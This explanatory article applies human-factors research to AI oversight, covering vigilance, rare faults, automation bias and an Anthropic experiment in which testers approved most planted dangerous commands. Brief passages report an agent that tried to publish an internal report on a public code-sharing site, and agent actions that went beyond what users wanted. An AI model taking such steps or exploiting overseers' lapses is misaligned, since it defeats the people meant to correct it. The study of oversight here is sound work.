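# Human-factors engineering for AI oversight: workload, fatigue, competence and override drills

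## What an AI overseer does and how human-factors engineering studies the job

An AI overseer is a person appointed to watch an AI system and to correct, override or stop it. The organisation that uses the system and appoints the overseer is called the deployer. Examples of overseers are a radiologist who checks the findings of diagnostic software and a recruiter who checks a program that ranks job applicants. To override the system is to replace, reverse or block one of its outputs or actions. Human-factors engineering, the discipline that fits work to human abilities and limits, has methods for testing whether a person can do this job with the time, screen and authority that the deployer provides.

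Many laws and company policies treat appointing an overseer as a safeguard in itself. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that a person's presence does not make oversight reliable. They say the design of current AI agents (systems that act on their own to carry out tasks) hinders oversight, and long use of automation wears down the judgement that oversight needs. Guidelines and interface messages tell users to "audit" and "double-check", but the mechanisms for doing so are almost entirely missing. Their paper presents a position, not an experiment, but Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, cite research in which overseers missed inaccurate outputs, intervened badly or added errors and biases of their own. In their view, the most critical problem is making a person responsible for preventing harm without giving that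 person the power to prevent it.

### The steps of the job

In an invented example, a retailer's AI agents issue refunds. Routine refunds go through immediately, but an overseer watches and can stop them. Risky refunds, such as large ones, wait for the overseer's approval. Each overseer works 12-hour shifts and reviews 30 risky refunds an hour, spending 90 seconds on each. That makes 360 reviews per shift. One in 500 risky refunds is faulty, so an overseer sees a faulty one on average once every 16 hours and 40 minutes of work, which is longer than a shift.

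Suppose an agent proposes to refund €400 for a coat that the retailer already refunded a week ago. The overseer first has to notice that something is wrong, which requires a visible sign, such as the earlier payment in the customer's history, and enough attention to see it. The overseer then has to work out whether the refund is a duplicate or the customer bought two coats, which requires the original records and some knowledge of how the agents go wrong. To decide, the overseer needs a refund policy that covers the case and the authority to refuse. To act, the overseer needs a control that works and enough time to use it before the money leaves. Finally, the overseer has to confirm the result in the payment ledger, because the agent may submit the blocked refund again under another number and only the ledger can show whether it was paid.

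The override fails if any one step fails. If five steps each succeeded 95% of the time, independently, all five would succeed together only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). A deployer that tests only whether its staff can spot a duplicate leaves the rest of the job untested.

The steps also change with the moment at which the person comes in. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, their report on a 2025 seminar, include a talk in which the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg separated several forms of human involvement. A human "in the loop" approves the system's outputs. A human "on the loop" monitors the system and can intervene. People may also examine an output afterwards, once somebody contests it. (The oversight duty in the EU AI Act applies while a system is in use, so it covers only some of these activities.)

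In the refund example, approval holds every risky refund until the overseer has checked it, which means spending 90 seconds on each of the 499 sound refunds that accompany a faulty one. Monitoring the routine refunds takes less time per refund, but nothing prompts the overseer, who has to spot the faulty refund as it goes through and stop it before the payment clears. Review afterwards is too late to stop the payment, but it is unhurried and can reveal a pattern across hundreds of refunds that no single refund would show.

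### What makes oversight effective

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk and derive from it four conditions that an overseer has to meet.

- Causal power is the power to establish a sufficient causal connection to the relevant part of the world. For refunds this means a block button that really holds the payment. Sterz and colleagues rule out "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button or a workplace that disregards the overseer's actions by default.
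- Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the decision situation: what the system is doing, which risks are present, and what each possible intervention would bring about. The overseer can be unsure of some things and still know enough.
- Self-control is the ability to choose any available course of action and follow through with it. Severe lack of sleep can remove it. So can tedium, as when the job of watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles is so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders.
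- Fitting intentions are intentions that suit the role, above all the wish to reduce risk. A racist who oversees a university admissions system and deliberately overwrites high rankings of applicants of colour may have power, knowledge and self-control, and is still an ineffective overseer.

Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility. So an overseer who has no working stop button or cannot see the relevant records is not morally responsible for the resulting harm, regardless of the job description. They warn against reading this as a legal rule.

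They deliberately leave competence off the list. On their account, a competent person knows what to do and is able to do it, so competence makes the four conditions more likely to be met but is not a fifth condition. They also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much of it a given setting requires. A measure that strengthens one condition can weaken another. For example, requiring overseers to explain their decisions may make them more attentive, but if they must file a report after every override, they may let a doubtful output pass to avoid the report.

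Participants in the 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany built these four conditions into a wider framework, which Gaube and colleagues published in March 2026. They define oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, and they assess its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The four conditions describe whether a person is in a position to prevent harm, and the framework adds the harm actually prevented, which a deployer can try to count. A deployer needs both, because a poor count shows that oversight is failing and the conditions help the deployer find out why.

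The framework separates a task layer, which contains the AI system, its users and their work, from an oversight layer, which contains the overseers, their tools and their organisation. Oversight often needs several layers. In real-time oversight, a person corrects or halts individual outputs, as the refund overseer does. In systemic oversight, developers or managers look at many cases together and retrain the system or redesign the work. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. Overseers at every layer repeat the same cycle of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding, intervening and monitoring the effects.

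Gaube and colleagues write that successful monitoring requires the relevant signs to be available and the overseer to detect them and interpret them correctly. Intervention requires that the overseer be able to act and that the action be feasible at that moment. They also distinguish three levels of ambition for oversight. At the lowest, a person takes over when the system fails. At the next, the person finds and overrides errors. At the highest, the person and system together do better than either would alone, which requires the person to correct bad outputs and leave good ones unchanged.

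The seminar group turned the framework into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. The hiring exercise exposed a risk that two appointed overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other. These trials show that people can use the template to find gaps on paper, but they do not measure whether overseers then prevent more harm. Gaube and colleagues also concede that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems of many interacting agents, which may need built-in limits before deployment.

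### Where human-factors engineering comes in

Engineers met most of these difficulties long before AI agents existed. Bainbridge (1983) described them in process plants and on flight decks in *Ironies of Automation*. Bainbridge observed that designers may regard the operator (the person at the controls) as unreliable and automate as much as they can. The operator keeps the tasks the designers could not automate, and has to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails.

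Automation makes both duties harder. Skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may have become an inexperienced one. Yet operators usually have to take over when something is wrong, which requires more skill than usual. They also need time to understand the current situation. Manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking control to get a feel for the process, but someone who must act at once cannot prepare this way. Bainbridge cited experiments to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. She also called checking the computer's decisions "an impossible task" for the operator, because the company installed the computer to make those decisions better than the operator can.

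How far that carries over to AI depends on whether checking a decision is easier than making it. The refund overseer can check a proposal in a minute or so against order and payment records that do not come from the agent. A person who receives an agent's long technical analysis, with no independent record to check it against, is much closer to Bainbridge's operator. The argument about fading skill applies in both cases, because it depends only on how seldom the person does the work.

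Bainbridge also proposed remedies. Where stopping is simple and cheap, the system should shut down automatically. If a person must monitor the computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by methods and at a speed that the person can follow, even if this is less efficient. Operators should practise manual control, either during the shift or on a simulator. Bainbridge advised against raising the computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. The most successful systems may need the most operator training, since their operators get the least practice in ordinary work.

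Nuclear regulators turned concerns of this kind into a procedure. Roth, O'Hara and colleagues recount in *Cognitive Task Analysis* that investigators of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power plant found that operators had struggled to understand what was happening. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) responded with a programme of safety improvements, including better control rooms. Its staff now review a plant's human factors against the NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711). The third revision dates from 2012, and O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues (2026) still refer to it for detailed review procedures. It has twelve elements in four groups, which have rough counterparts in the refund example.

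| Group | Element | Counterpart in the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and analysis | Programme management | A team with authority over how oversight works |
| | Operating experience review | Lessons from past refund errors and similar systems |
| | Function analysis and allocation | Which refunds the agents settle and which wait for a person |
| | Task analysis | The steps, information and time that one approval takes |
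| | Staffing and qualifications | The number of overseers on a shift and what they must know |
| | Treatment of important human actions | Special care for the costliest failures, such as failing to stop the agents |
| Design | Interface design | The approval screen, alerts and stop control |
| | Procedure development | Written steps for blocking, escalating and stopping |
| | Training programme development | Instruction and practice based on the tasks |
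| Verification and validation | Human factors verification and validation | A check of the screen against the task analysis, then a realistic trial of people and system together |
| Implementation and operation | Design implementation | A check that the live system matches the tested one |
| | Human performance monitoring | Continuing checks that performance has not slipped |

Reviewers work from the plant's safety goals down to functions, then to tasks, and then to jobs, screens, procedures and training. A deployer that buys an AI system first and then looks for somebody to watch it reverses this order, and is likely to leave the overseer with whatever tasks the designers could not automate, as Bainbridge described.

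A retailer does not need a nuclear-scale review. The NRC itself now adjusts the effort under its *Development of Scalable Human Factors Engineering Review Plans* (2026). Staff match the depth of review to a design's safety significance, novelty and implications for human performance, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation*. A harder problem in applying nuclear methods to AI is that AI systems may change far more often than reactors do. In principle, NUREG-0711 addresses this by requiring applicants to update the task analysis when a modification affects important human actions. For an AI system, that could mean updating the analysis after each significant model update.

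### Task analysis of one approval

Task analysis is the study of what people must do to fulfil their part in a system. Under the NRC criteria, the analyst first chooses the tasks to study, including recognising that automation has failed and responding to the failure. The analyst then writes a detailed narrative of what people do and uses it to work out which alarms, information and controls each task needs, how the tasks depend on one another, how long each takes, how many people it needs and what they must know.

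For actions that matter most to safety, the analyst also compares the time available with the time required. The analyst estimates the time required by adding up small components, such as acknowledging an alarm or choosing a procedure, then adds a margin and justifies it. The sequence may rely only on displays and controls that would work in the situation under study. In the refund example, 30 risky actions an hour leave 120 seconds for each. The overseer needs 90 of those seconds, which leaves 30 for watching routine refunds and everything else.

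Traditional task analysis grew out of Frederick Taylor's time-and-motion studies of factory workers. Roth and colleagues see four limits in it now that operators mostly supervise automation. It records visible actions but reveals little about how people reach decisions. It tends to describe the work as designers and trainers think it should go. It gives only a coarse account of what makes a situation difficult, and it suits planned sequences better than unforeseen events. Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods that fill these gaps. Analysts interview experienced staff about past incidents, observe them at work, or ask them to think aloud while they solve real or simulated problems. An overseer's visible output may be a single click, so these methods capture most of the job.

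A short analysis of one refund approval might look like this. The times are invented and add up to the 90 seconds.

| Step | What the overseer does | What the step needs | Seconds | A way to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Reads the request and looks for anything that does not fit | Amount, item and customer history on one screen | 20 | The screen shows only the agent's own summary |
| Diagnose | Compares the request with order, delivery and payment records | Original records; knowledge of typical agent errors | 40 | Records load slowly and the overseer skips them |
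| Decide | Applies the refund policy | Clear limits and authority to refuse | 15 | The policy does not cover the case |
| Act | Approves, blocks or passes the case to a supervisor | Controls that work | 5 | Approval takes one click and blocking takes a long form |
| Confirm | Checks the payment status | A reading from the ledger | 10 | The agent submits the refund again |

Several of these failures would happen however diligent the overseer was. If the agent's summary omits the earlier refund and the screen shows nothing else, even the most careful overseer will approve the duplicate. Other entries, such as the slow records, encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself.

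The average time per refund can also mislead. A faulty refund may require phone calls and a written report. Even if this took ten minutes, one faulty refund in 500 would raise the average by only about one second, so a deployer that plans shifts around the average leaves almost no time to handle it.

Each decision has one of four outcomes. Blocking a faulty refund is a catch, and approving one is a miss. Blocking a sound refund is a false alarm, and approving one is the correct and usual result. The catch rate is the share of real faults that the overseer notices and acts on, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good outputs that the overseer wrongly treats as faulty. Both rates are needed because the percentage of correct decisions is almost worthless when faults are rare. An overseer who approves everything unread decides correctly on 99.8% of the refunds but catches no faults.

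## Why overseers miss faults

An overseer who has the right records, enough time and a working block button can still approve a faulty output. Psychologists have studied three causes for decades: people get worse at detecting faults the longer they watch, they overlook things that rarely occur, and they check less when a machine seems to have done the checking for them. Watching a reliable AI system exposes an overseer to all three at once. The remedies differ, so a deployer needs to know which cause is responsible and cannot tell from the catch rate alone.

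### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory is a mathematical account of how people decide whether something is present when the evidence is uncertain. In the refund example, each refund looks more or less suspicious to the overseer. Faulty refunds look more suspicious on average, but some look ordinary, and some sound refunds look odd. The theory therefore treats the levels of suspicion for sound and faulty refunds as two overlapping bell curves of equal width. The overseer objects whenever the level of suspicion passes a threshold.

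Two numbers describe such an overseer. Sensitivity (d′, pronounced "d-prime") is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. An overseer with a d′ of 0 cannot tell faults from good output at all. The criterion (c) is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves, and a positive value means that the overseer is reluctant to object. Both follow from the catch rate and the false-alarm rate:

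d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.842 and z(5%) is −1.645.

Suppose an overseer catches 80% of faulty refunds and wrongly blocks 5% of sound ones. Then d′ is 0.842 + 1.645, or about 2.49, and the criterion, c, is about 0.40. Customers complain about delays, so the overseer grows reluctant to block anything, and false alarms fall to 1%. The overseer's ability has not changed, so d′ is still 2.49. Since z(1%) is −2.326, z(catch rate) is now 2.49 − 2.326, or about 0.16. The criterion has risen to 1.08, and the overseer now misses about 44% of faults instead of 20%.

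This reluctance is understandable because most objections are wrong. With one fault in 500, a batch of 10,000 refunds contains 20 faulty ones. At the first setting, the overseer blocks 16 of them along with 499 sound refunds, so only about 3% of the objections are correct. An overseer who is wrong 97 times in 100 will probably start to object less. At the second setting, about 10% of objections are correct.

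The best threshold depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If they were equally bad, an overseer with this sensitivity would make the fewest errors by objecting so rarely that about 90% of faults got through. The first setting is best only if a miss is roughly 184 times as bad as a false alarm. If the deployer doesn't state this ratio, each overseer has to guess it.

The catch rate can also fall from 80% to 56% because the overseer becomes worse at telling faults from good output, or approves some refunds without reading them.

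| What changed | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 5% | 2.49 | 0.40 |
| The overseer is more reluctant to object | 56% | 1% | 2.49 | 1.08 |
| The overseer is worse at telling faults from good output | 56% | 17% | 1.12 | 0.40 |
| The overseer approves 30% of refunds unread | 56% | 3.5% | 1.96 | 0.83 |

An overseer who is reluctant to flag faults may need different instructions on how to weigh missed faults against false alarms, while one who has lost sensitivity may need better records or more knowledge of the system. Neither change helps when overseers approve refunds without reading them. In the data, these unread approvals look like a mixture of lower sensitivity and greater reluctance, which has caused problems in vigilance research.

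Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection theory to AI oversight. They treat effective oversight as reliably detecting errors and then intervening effectively, and they describe detection by the overseer's sensitivity and response bias (the criterion). They count unfair outputs as errors, as well as inaccurate ones. Unfair outputs are harder to count, because an overseer's catch rate and false-alarm rate can be calculated only after someone has established which outputs were faulty. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, point out that fairness has several definitions that cannot all hold at once. Two assessors using different definitions could therefore give the same overseer different catch rates.

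### The vigilance decrement

During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth observed that radar operators detected fewer targets the longer they watched (*An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*). He reproduced this decline in the laboratory with a clock test, in which a pointer moved round a dial in regular steps and the observer had to report an occasional double step. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, review the 75 years of research that followed Mackworth's first report in 1948. Mackworth found a robust decline in detection after the first half-hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging observers to be especially attentive had no effect.

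The decline can begin much sooner. *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously* (Sharpe, Horne and Blacker, 2026) cites a review of occupational research that found performance falling within 5 to 15 minutes in military, healthcare, nuclear, air traffic control and water-safety work. Lifeguards' performance fell after as little as five minutes. Sharpe and colleagues suspect that sustained attention has a biological limit, though they call this an open question. They also acknowledge arguments that laboratory results do not always apply to real operations and that experienced staff can partly compensate.

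Researchers still disagree about what declines during a long watch. In 1963, two teams studied the question with signal detection theory. Broadbent and Gregory found that observers became more reluctant to report a target, while J. Mackworth and Taylor found that observers became less able to detect one, which is a loss of sensitivity. Parasuraman tried to reconcile the results in 1979. In the studies Parasuraman reviewed, sensitivity fell only when events came quickly and the observer had to compare each one with a remembered standard. In Parasuraman's own first experiment, observers became more reluctant to report targets in every condition. In 1995, See and colleagues pooled 138 conditions from 42 studies and found losses of sensitivity in a much wider range of tasks.

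Thomson and colleagues later argued that many of these losses are artefacts, because observers in modern vigilance tasks make so few false alarms that the measured rate can hardly fall further. Suppose an observer catches 80% of targets and raises one false alarm in 200 harmless events, which gives a d′ of 3.42. The observer then becomes more reluctant to respond and catches only 55%. If d′ is unchanged, the false-alarm rate should drop to about one in 2,000, but a test with 200 harmless events can only record zero. Researchers cannot compute z(0), so they commonly enter half an event instead, or one in 400. The calculated d′ then falls to 2.93, even though the observer's sensitivity has not changed. A deployer will have the same problem if its overseers rarely object.

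Lapses of attention can also distort the figures. When researchers reanalysed a large data set using a method that allows for lapses, they found evidence of lapses rather than of lower sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate conclude that a measured loss of sensitivity can be an artefact, but that this does not justify rejecting such losses in all vigilance tasks. If Parasuraman's pattern holds for AI oversight, a real loss is most likely in a fast stream that the overseer judges from memory, such as the routine refunds. The risky refunds arrive every two minutes with records attached, so it is more plausible there that the overseer grows reluctant to flag faults or approves refunds without reading them.

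The cause of the decline is also unsettled. According to *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement*, the predominant view is that monitoring is hard mental work that gradually uses up a limited supply of attention. A rival view is that mind wandering causes the decline. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* reports that regular feedback reduced the decline, which fits poorly with the limited-supply view because it is unclear why feedback would restore that supply. Another explanation is that observers begin by expecting too many targets and report fewer as they learn how rare targets are. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, still treat the cause as a central problem, and Klein and Feltmate expect several explanations to be true.

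The dispute matters more for task design than for scheduling. Under any of these explanations, the refund overseer's 12-hour shift is far too long for unbroken monitoring, and lost sleep can make the decline worse. But if mind wandering is the main cause, making the task more engaging could help as much as making it shorter.

### Rare faults

An overseer who has just started work can also miss a fault when faults are rare. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target. People missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Later experiments found the same effect with baggage scans, driving hazards and mammograms.

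The effect grows as targets become rarer. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, examined millions of searches from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. In the refund example, 0.2% of risky refunds are faulty, and each kind of fault is rarer. If duplicates make up a tenth of the faults, an overseer sees one duplicate in 5,000 refunds, or about one every 14 shifts.

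Most of the evidence suggests that people miss rare targets because they are reluctant to report them. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people required much stronger evidence before reporting one (a standardised difference of 1.80, which is very large), but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. Professionals such as radiologists and security officers did not reliably differ from novices. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Smaller studies reported larger effects, a possible sign of publication bias, and more than half of the eligible results lacked the data needed for the analysis. Few of the experiments used targets that appeared less than 1% of the time, though many real faults are that rare.

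Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift towards reluctance when people were told after every decision whether they were right. This seems to contradict the vigilance research, in which feedback helps. It probably happens because, when faults are rare, nearly every message confirms that there was nothing to find, so the person learns to expect nothing. Feedback that draws attention to misses has the opposite effect. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, reduced misses by mixing in known targets with feedback, but mostly misses of the kind of target they had inserted.

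Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They had 60 people search 1,420 displays each for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the displays, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the task. On displays that contained a T, the rare-target group reported mind wandering more often, and mind wandering was associated with more misses. In most of the analyses, the target's rarity added little to the researchers' predictions once they accounted for mind wandering.

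Dewis and colleagues favor the explanation that the rarity of targets causes some misses directly and others by letting attention drift. The evidence is limited because participants reported their own attention, the questions may have refocused it, and a target in one display out of ten is common by the standards of AI oversight. Still, the result gives a deployer reason to doubt that instructing overseers to object more readily will be enough, because the instruction cannot help an overseer who is thinking about something else.

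### Automation bias and complacency

In the experiments on rare targets, people usually searched without help. A person overseeing an AI normally also sees the AI's answer, which changes how they search. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the experiments on this effect and distinguishes two related problems.

Complacency is a failure to monitor automation closely enough. It arises when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. For example, an overseer may be on the phone about one refund while others go through automatically. This is one reason to measure workload. Automation bias leads to errors of omission, in which the overseer fails to act because the system raised no alert, and errors of commission, in which the overseer follows a wrong recommendation.

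Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in both novices and experts. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and training and instructions did not prevent automation bias, which affected teams as well as individuals. They attributed both problems to where people direct their attention, so an overseer may look at the right record and still not take it in. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on a system's output, but overseers can know about the tendency and still have it.

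Relying on a machine is sometimes reasonable. If an agent is right 499 times in 500, an overseer who checks every refund in full will almost always confirm what the agent proposed. Checking less saves effort, and the overseer sees no drawback in daily work until a fault gets through. The harm comes from checking less where the agent is weak, which overseers can avoid only if they know where it is weak.

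A deployer can distinguish the causes by comparing how often overseers catch faults under different conditions. If overseers catch fewer faults of the same kind in the last half-hour of a watch than in the first, time on task is a likely cause. If they catch common kinds of fault but miss rare ones that are no harder to see, rarity is a likely cause. If they spot a fault in the records alone but miss it when the agent's recommendation appears alongside, the recommendation is misleading them. Real faults are too scarce for these comparisons, so a deployer would need to plant known errors in the work without causing harm.

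### Anthropic's test of permission prompts

The AI company Anthropic ran a large test of this kind on Claude Code, its coding agent, which writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. In manual mode, the agent shows a permission prompt before running a command, and the user approves or rejects it. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) compares manual mode with "auto mode", in which a classifier (a program that sorts commands into safe and dangerous) approves or rejects commands instead.

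Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it caused no harm.

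The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, but the classifier's rate stayed the same.

The testers would also have added little as a second check on the classifier. They caught only 6 of the 116 commands it missed, so together they would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, raising the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier caught (137 of 937) but only about 5% of those it missed, so the commands that were hard for the classifier seem to have been hard for people too.

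The pattern fits the research on vigilance and rare targets, since each tester saw only one dangerous command among many harmless ones. But this also means that the fall from 17% to 5% compares different testers. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized the command's position. People who click through prompts quickly may be more likely to reach their fiftieth prompt, which could account for part of the fall.

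The most serious gap is that Anthropic does not report the testers' false-alarm rate, the share of harmless commands they rejected, so nobody can calculate their sensitivity (d′). If they rejected 3%, their d′ was about 0.8, and they could barely tell dangerous commands from safe ones. If they rejected only 0.1%, it was about 2.0, and they could tell the difference fairly well but almost never objected. Anthropic also reports no false-alarm rate for the classifier in this experiment, and a classifier that blocked everything would have caught 100%. Anthropic's earlier engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* does report that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees. It also let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Those figures come from other commands and possibly another version of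 the classifier, but they make it unlikely that the classifier caught 89% by blocking indiscriminately.

The testers may have been careless because they worked in a test environment and had nothing to lose if a command deleted the code. Developers protecting their own projects might read more closely. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful. Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the result to justify a change to the product, so it had an interest in a low human score. The gap is too large to attribute easily to these weaknesses alone, but 13.6% is not a general catch rate for human overseers.

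Records of ordinary use make the low figure more credible. Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission prompts, and 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts. When the agent presents a plan for approval, users reject 39%. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that people examine plans more closely than single commands. That is plausible, because plans come up less often and concern something the user cares about. But these percentages don't measure how often users catch faults. Users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, and most single commands probably deserve approval.

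### Programmers checking an agent's code

A prompt takes a second to approve, so the testers may not have read it. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied people who had time to examine the work and mostly tried to. In preliminary interviews, 12 regular users of AI said they checked less once a system had done well for a while. The researchers then gave 36 programmers six short tasks each, in which a coding agent wrote a function and the programmer had to decide whether it was ready to hand over.

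The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks. In two others, it contained a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and a comment identified the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a silent defect, so the checks passed even though the code broke one of the written requirements. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

The programmers found and fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. They were usually confident even in the 43 tasks they did not resolve, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of them, or 79%. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks they resolved and 5.8 minutes on those they did not. The extra time may have helped them find the defect, but finding and fixing it also takes time, so the difference does not prove that slower checking would catch more defects.

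Dissanayake and colleagues traced where each attempt failed. In 65 of the 71 tasks, the programmer did something beyond running the required checks, so inaction explains few of the misses. In 23 tasks, the extra effort was generic, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own work. In 40 tasks, the programmers examined a risk specific to the task, and in 35 of these they produced evidence that could reveal the defect. They recognised the defect in 30 tasks and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more defects by inspecting and editing the code directly.

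Overseers can check an agent's work and still miss a fault if they choose the wrong test. In one task, an agent had to calculate a customer's balance, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example or testing a cancelled charge would not expose the error, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. To think of that test, the programmer had to ask how this particular calculation could go wrong. Advanced programmers resolved 57% of silent defects, intermediate ones 39% and beginners 17%, but frequent use of AI agents made no difference to how many they resolved.

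The programmers did better in the second half, after seeing the results of their first three tasks. They resolved 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. The improvement came mainly from recognising defects, since they were no more likely to do extra checks. Their confidence did not become a better guide to their success. One participant reported suspecting "a trap in the questions", and such suspicion would make the second half a poor guide to ordinary work. Two-thirds of the tasks contained a defect of some kind, far more than an overseer would normally meet. The rare-target effect could therefore make real performance worse, although the participants had little at stake and might check their own projects more carefully.

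A visible failure seemed to make people alert for a short time. The programmers resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came directly after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people. The difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.046), and a simpler comparison of all silent defects before and after a visible failure found no difference (39% against 40%). Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. It would fit the idea that one success is enough to restore trust, but the evidence is too weak for a deployer to base a schedule of reminders on it.

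The researchers also looked for physical signs of poor oversight, using glasses that tracked the programmers' gaze and a watch that recorded heart and breathing measures. Across all silent-defect tasks, the programmers' eyes rested on fewer points per minute when they resolved the defect, but the pattern reversed among the 16 people who resolved one defect and missed another. The heart and breathing measures did not differ between resolved and missed defects, and the pulse signal from the glasses was too noisy to use. Pauses in typing were more informative. The programmers spent 62% of the time not typing on resolved tasks and 43% on missed ones, perhaps because they were reading and thinking. A monitoring tool that treated these pauses as inattention might therefore flag careful work.

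### Replacing routine approval or redesigning it

Anthropic responded to its results by replacing routine approval with auto mode, which has been the default for new sessions on several of its plans since 14 August 2026. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the tool returns to manual approval. In October the company announced the same default for most of its Claude apps.

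Research on attention gives this policy some support. Sharpe and colleagues describe watching automation for rare, unpredictable failures as perhaps the worst possible fit for human attention. They want designers to divide the work according to what people and machines can each sustain, instead of asking people for more vigilance. Their suggestions include structured staff rotation and automation that adapts to the operator's state, but not removing people.

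The case for keeping a person is strongest where the decision depends on something only a person knows or has the authority to decide. Gaube and colleagues write that some problems of high-risk AI "may only be ameliorated by human oversight". For example, in most of the misses Anthropic examined, its classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it, which the user is best placed to judge. Anthropic also wrote that auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and it still advises users to review such changes themselves.

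Defenders of redesign can argue that the experiments tested bad forms of approval. People tend to click without reading when a prompt shows them one command after another and nearly all are harmless. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that systems should make clear what a passed check proves, point out requirements that nobody has tested and help the user construct a test that could reveal a fault. They did not test any of these ideas, so the benefit remains a hypothesis.

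Users often reject plans, so another possibility is to have them approve plans instead of individual commands. They would make fewer decisions and see each one in context. But a plan cannot cover what an agent does when the plan fails. In one incident at Anthropic, the agent could not upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but the classifier stopped it. A person who had approved the original plan would have had no reason to expect that step.

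The retailer could also combine the two approaches by letting a classifier screen the refunds and send only the suspicious ones to a person. Suppose the classifier catches 83% of faults and wrongly flags 0.4% of sound refunds, as Anthropic's did with coding actions. From 10,000 refunds with 20 faults, it would flag about 57, about 17 of them faulty. Roughly three in ten of the refunds the overseer reviews would be faulty, instead of one in 500, which removes most of the rare-target problem and leaves far more time for each case.

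However, nobody reviews the three or four faults that the classifier missed. If the overseer recognises 80% of the faulty refunds among those flagged, the arrangement stops 66% of all faults (0.83 × 0.80). An overseer who reviewed every refund would do better if they still caught 80% of faults, but worse if their rate had fallen to 56%. If the retailer blocks every flagged refund and lets the overseer release only those with clear proof, the combined rate can approach 83%, but more sound refunds will be delayed.

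So the choice depends on how well the deployer's overseers perform under current conditions, and on whether the classifier misses the same faults they do. Neither experiment measured this for a redesigned form of approval. A fair comparison would test overseers using the existing prompt, overseers using a redesigned prompt, and a classifier on the same actions, with faults as rare as in real use, and report the faults caught and false alarms for each.

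## Measuring workload and setting how much one person oversees

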